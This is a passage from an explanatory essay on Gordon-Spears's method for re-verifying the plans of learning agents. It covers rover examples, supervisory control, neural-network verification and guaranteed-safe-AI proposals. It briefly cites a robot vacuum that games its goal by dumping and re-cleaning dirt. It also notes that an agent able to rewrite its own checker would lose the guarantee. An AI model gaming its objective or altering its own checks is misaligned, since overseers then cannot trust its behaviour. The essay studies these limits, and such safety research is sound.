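An agent that can recheck its plan in milliseconds still has to decide what to do when the check fails. Gordon leaves that problem to future work, along with plans that involve probabilities, properties with time limits, changes that come in batches, and the question of which properties would express Asimov's laws.

### Repair, probabilities and deadlines

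When a full model check fails, it produces a counterexample, a sequence of actions that the plan allows and the property forbids. Gordon expects the agent to use the counterexample to guide how it repairs the plan or picks a different change. The fast test for Response properties only accepts or rejects, so an agent that relies on it can try another change but has nothing to base a repair on. Gordon wanted to compare how long a repair takes with how long it takes to keep trying changes until one passes.

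Probabilities are a more serious problem because deletion is not always safe when a rule limits them. Suppose a rover takes a northern route with probability 50%, a southern route with probability 49% and a steep slope with probability 1%, and the rule is that the chance of taking the slope must not exceed 1%. The northern route becomes blocked, so the rover deletes it and keeps the relative odds of the other two. The chance of taking the slope is now 0.01/0.50, or 2%. The plan allows fewer sequences than before, but it breaks the rule. Gordon's proof does not apply here because it covers rules about what can happen, not how likely it is.

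Deadlines are easier to handle when they are measured in steps. "Whenever the far rover delivers, the lander receives within three steps" can be written in ordinary linear temporal logic, so deleting a transition or narrowing its condition preserves it. The fast test for widened conditions is also sound for such rules, because its proof replaces actions one for one and every response stays at the same step. Deadlines in seconds are harder because the steps in these plans have no duration. Gordon suggests handling them with timed automata, which add clocks to a plan.

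Checking one change at a time can also block a harmless combination of changes. Suppose two rovers that must never send on the same radio channel try to swap channels. Whichever rover switches first would be on the other's channel, so the check rejects either change. If one rover can wait, it can delete its sending action, let the other switch, and then add an action for sending on the free channel. But an agent that tries random changes may not find that order. Sokolsky and Smolka's checker, which takes a whole set of changes at once, could test the swap directly.

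The two halves of Asimov's First Law resemble Gordon's two types of property. "Never injure a person" is like an Invariance property. The ban on letting a person come to harm through inaction is more like a Response property, which would require the robot to eventually help whenever a person is in danger. This rule has no deadline, so a robot would satisfy it even if it arrived after the person had died. The properties also cover only actions, so a designer would have to represent the danger as an action by some other agent and decide what counts as danger and as help. Gordon writes that Weld and Etzioni made some initial suggestions but that much more work remains.

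### When the plan misdescribes the world

An agent whose plan passes every check can still misbehave. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, explain that a verification theorem has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behavior satisfies requirements ψ". The agent can therefore fail because φ is false or ψ does not capture what people want.

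Gordon assumes that each agent correctly observes the other agents' actions, or hears about them, whenever its plan depends on them. In the mission example, suppose the lander is transmitting while rover I receives. Rover I then moves to DELIVERING, and the lander should move to RECEIVING. If the lander mistakes rover I's action for a delivery, it stays in TRANSMITTING. On the next step, rover I delivers and the lander may transmit, which P1 forbids. The model checker's result is correct for the joint plan, but that plan has no transition for a misheard message.

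The assumptions can also leave out other systems that the agent affects. Gordon describes a 1991 power shortage in New York, when AT&T tried to help by putting its own generators on the local grid. By Gordon's account, this caused an overload that cut AT&T's own power and brought down its regional network, and the failure spread until air travel stopped nationwide. Gordon argues from this case that adaptive network controllers need verification. But checking AT&T's plan would have caught the problem only if the model had included the power grid and its connections to the other networks.

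Russell and colleagues illustrate a faulty requirement with a robot vacuum cleaner that must clean up as much dirt as possible. It can satisfy this by repeatedly dumping out its dirt and cleaning it up again. They argue that nobody can verify a specification the way one verifies a program, because there is no separate formal definition of "desirable" to compare it with. As a partial answer to false assumptions, they suggest verifying that a system acts correctly given the information it has. The lander would pass that test because it followed its plan based on what it heard, but the delivery and the transmission would still collide.

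### Gordon-Spears's later work

Besides the rover example, Gordon had already applied the method to a board game between two agents. One agent evolved its strategy, and a program re-verified the strategy during evolution. The property it checked concerned a kind of cyclic behavior on the board, and the plans and learning operators differed slightly from those in the paper. Gordon took this as an early sign that the method could extend to other applications, but reported no measurements from the game.

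The next project dealt with changes that the agents do not choose. From 2000, Gordon worked with Kiriakos Kiriakidis on supervisory control, a branch of control theory that also uses finite-state automata. One automaton, the plant, describes everything a group of machines can do. Another, the supervisor, restricts the plant by blocking some events. The supervisor can block a controllable event, such as the start of a delivery, but not an uncontrollable one, such as a breakdown.

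In *Reconfigurable robot teams*, Gordon-Spears and Kiriakidis (2004) consider teams in which a robot may go offline. Their supervisor blocks only controllable events, but its structure adapts to uncontrollable ones. After a robot drops out, learning and verification together restore supervision and the guarantees about the team's behavior.

The rover mission shows why a team needs this. Every transition in the lander's plan depends on whether rover I receives or delivers. If rover I breaks down and does neither, the lander has no next state, even though its own plan has not changed. A method that only approves or rejects the lander's own changes cannot fix that. Of the later projects, this one comes closest to the plan repair that the 2000 paper left out, and it also allows for some change outside the plan.

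Gordon-Spears also continued to write about the general idea. Spears (2009), a curriculum vitae, lists *APT Agents* (2001). APT stands for "adaptive, predictable and timely" and is another name for Asimovian agents. In a three-page note in *Asimov's Laws*, Gordon-Spears (2002) starts from the distrust that commercial and military decision-makers feel toward fully autonomous agents, and asks what researchers can do about it. A longer chapter, *Assuring the Behavior of Adaptive Agents*, appeared in 2006 in *Agent Technology from a Formal Perspective*, edited by Rouff, Hinchey and colleagues.

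Spears's curriculum vitae also lists work relevant to where properties come from. She co-authored *Learning Constraints via Demonstration for Safe Planning* (2007) and later papers on inferring safety constraints for airspace planning. If a program can learn constraints from demonstrations, the user doesn't have to write every rule by hand. But re-verification enforces whatever constraint it receives, so any error in a learned constraint carries over into the guarantee.

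The 2006 chapter reached AI safety researchers through an article by Russell and colleagues, which accompanied an open letter with over 8,000 signatures. They cite the chapter in one sentence, as one of two sources on partial programs. In a partial program, the designer constrains a learning agent's behavior by fixing the program's structure and leaving certain choices to learning.

This arrangement is more restrictive than the one in the 2000 paper. If learning only selects among actions that a verified plan already permits, the agent never needs to re-verify, for the same reason that deletion is safe. Gordon's agents need a check because they can also add actions and transitions that the designer left out.

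### Why neural networks need a different method

Gordon's algorithms are fast because they can go straight to the table entries that a change affects. A neural network has no such table. It computes its output from its input using a large set of numbers called weights, and a training step usually changes many of them slightly. Each weight can influence the output for many inputs, so a step that corrects the network's behavior on one input may alter it on others.

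A designer could try to turn the network into a table by listing its output for every possible input. With 20 yes-or-no sensor readings, the table would have 1,048,576 rows, about as many as Gordon's largest joint plan has entries. For a grayscale image of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades, the table would have about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ rows.

Safe learning operators are also hard to carry over to neural networks, because lowering a weight, unlike deleting a transition, can make an agent act in situations where it previously did not. Suppose an agent transmits whenever the score wx + 0.8 is above zero, where x is a sensor reading and w is a weight. With w = 1, the score is 1.8 at x = 1 and −0.2 at x = −1, so the agent transmits only in the first case. Training then lowers w to 0.5 to make transmission less likely at x = 1. The score there falls to 1.3, but the score at x = −1 rises to 0.3, so the agent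 now transmits in both cases.

A designer can get the effect of deletion by putting a fixed filter between the network and the machinery it controls. If the filter always blocks a certain action, training cannot make the agent perform it. Filtering is harder when an action is dangerous only in some situations, because the filter has to recognize those situations. If it uses another neural network to do so, that network needs verification too.

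Statistical testing doesn't require looking inside the network, but it gives a weaker guarantee. To be 95% confident that a network fails on fewer than one input in a million, a tester needs about three million random inputs without a failure. The result applies only to inputs drawn from the same source, and the tester has to start again after each training step because the weights have changed. Russell and colleagues similarly complain that most bounds from statistical learning theory assume unrealistically simple settings and even then require prohibitively large samples.

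### Reusing a proof or limiting the update

Reusing the structure of a network's previous proof can make rechecking faster. Many networks consist of units that compute a weighted sum z of their inputs and output max(0, z). A unit is "on" if z is positive and "off" otherwise. In a case where every unit is fixed as on or off, the network's output is a linear function of its input, and a program can calculate its worst value exactly.

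A verifier can test a rule such as "the score for braking exceeds the score for accelerating at every distance below ten meters". It first computes rough bounds on the scores. If these are too loose to settle the question, it picks a unit in the network and considers the "on" and "off" cases separately. It keeps splitting until every case passes or it finds a violation. The splits form a tree, and in the worst case the number of cases doubles with every unit.

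After a training step, an incremental verifier can start from the old proof's tree of cases. Every unit is still either on or off, so the old cases cover every input, whatever the new weights are. The verifier recomputes the bounds for each final case and splits a case further only if its bounds no longer prove the rule. A proof that ended in 1,000 cases also passed through 999 intermediate ones. If all the final cases still pass, the verifier doesn't have to recheck the intermediate ones or choose where to split.

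The incremental network verifier saves work in a different way from Gordon's search. Her restarted search can ignore most of the plan, while the verifier has to revisit every final case because the update may have affected all of them. Like her search, it can lose its advantage. After a large update, the old splits may no longer be useful, and starting again may have been faster.

Another approach is to calculate in advance how far the weights can move without breaking the rule. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 100 inputs, each between −1 and 1, and the verifier has proved that the score is at least 0.5 for every allowed input. The rule requires it to stay at or above zero. If no weight moves by more than ε, the score changes by at most 100ε. Any update with

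100ε ≤ 0.5, or ε ≤ 0.005

is therefore safe, whatever data or training method produced it. The learner can cut back any larger update to fit this limit and continue without a new check.

The limit applies to the total distance from the verified weights, so ten steps of 0.001 in the same direction would exceed it. When the learner reaches the edge of the safe region, it has to verify the network again and compute a new region.

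Additional layers tend to shrink the region. Suppose the 100 inputs first go to 100 units of the type above, and the score is the sum of the units' outputs, each multiplied by 0.1 or −0.1. Training changes only the first layer. Each unit's output can then change by up to 100ε, and the score by up to

100 × 0.1 × 100ε = 1,000ε

so the limit falls to 0.0005. This estimate assumes that every change pushes the score in the worst direction, which may be impossible. A more careful calculation could give a larger region, but a simple one rejects many harmless updates.

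An update inside a certified region needs no new check, so the region plays the same role as a safe learning operator. But Gordon's operators are safe for plans of any size, however many times the agent applies them, while a certified region is specific to one set of weights and one rule.

As described here, both network methods also cover only one decision at a time. They can prove that the network brakes for every input in a given range, but not that every delivery eventually gets a response. To prove that, a verifier has to follow the network's decisions over time, which requires a model of how the world reacts to each action. A plan includes this information in its transitions, but a network doesn't.

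### Guarantees for systems that keep changing

Researchers disagree about how far such guarantees can extend to general AI systems. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), including Russell and Tegmark, proposed an approach that requires a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that provides a guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the model.

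Russell and colleagues had earlier argued that verification could reach very large systems if researchers learned how to combine guarantees about components into guarantees about the whole. They pointed to seL4, an operating-system kernel with a mathematical proof that it meets its specification. Gordon's results illustrate a difficulty with this for systems that learn. A change to one agent's plan can pass that agent's own recheck and still break a safety property of the joint plan.

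The same article raises a problem for systems that repeatedly modify or replace themselves. An AI that relies only on what it can prove might build a successor that reasons in the same way. To rely on the successor's proofs, it would have to prove that this way of reasoning is sound. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently powerful, consistent formal system cannot prove even its own consistency. Russell and colleagues were unsure whether anyone could overcome this obstacle.

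Gordon's agents avoid the problem of trusting a modified reasoner because learning changes the plan but not the model checker. The checker searches a finite set of states and does not have to establish that another reasoner is trustworthy. This protection lasts only as long as the learner cannot change the checker. An agent that could rewrite its own checker, perhaps to make it faster, would need some other reason to trust the new version.

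If the world model turns out to be wrong, the agent also has to repeat its checks with a corrected model, even if its own plan hasn't changed. But in Gordon's cycle, only a change to a plan leads to re-verification in the field. A lander that learns its radio sometimes receives rover I's signals incorrectly would therefore not run a check until it next edits its plan.
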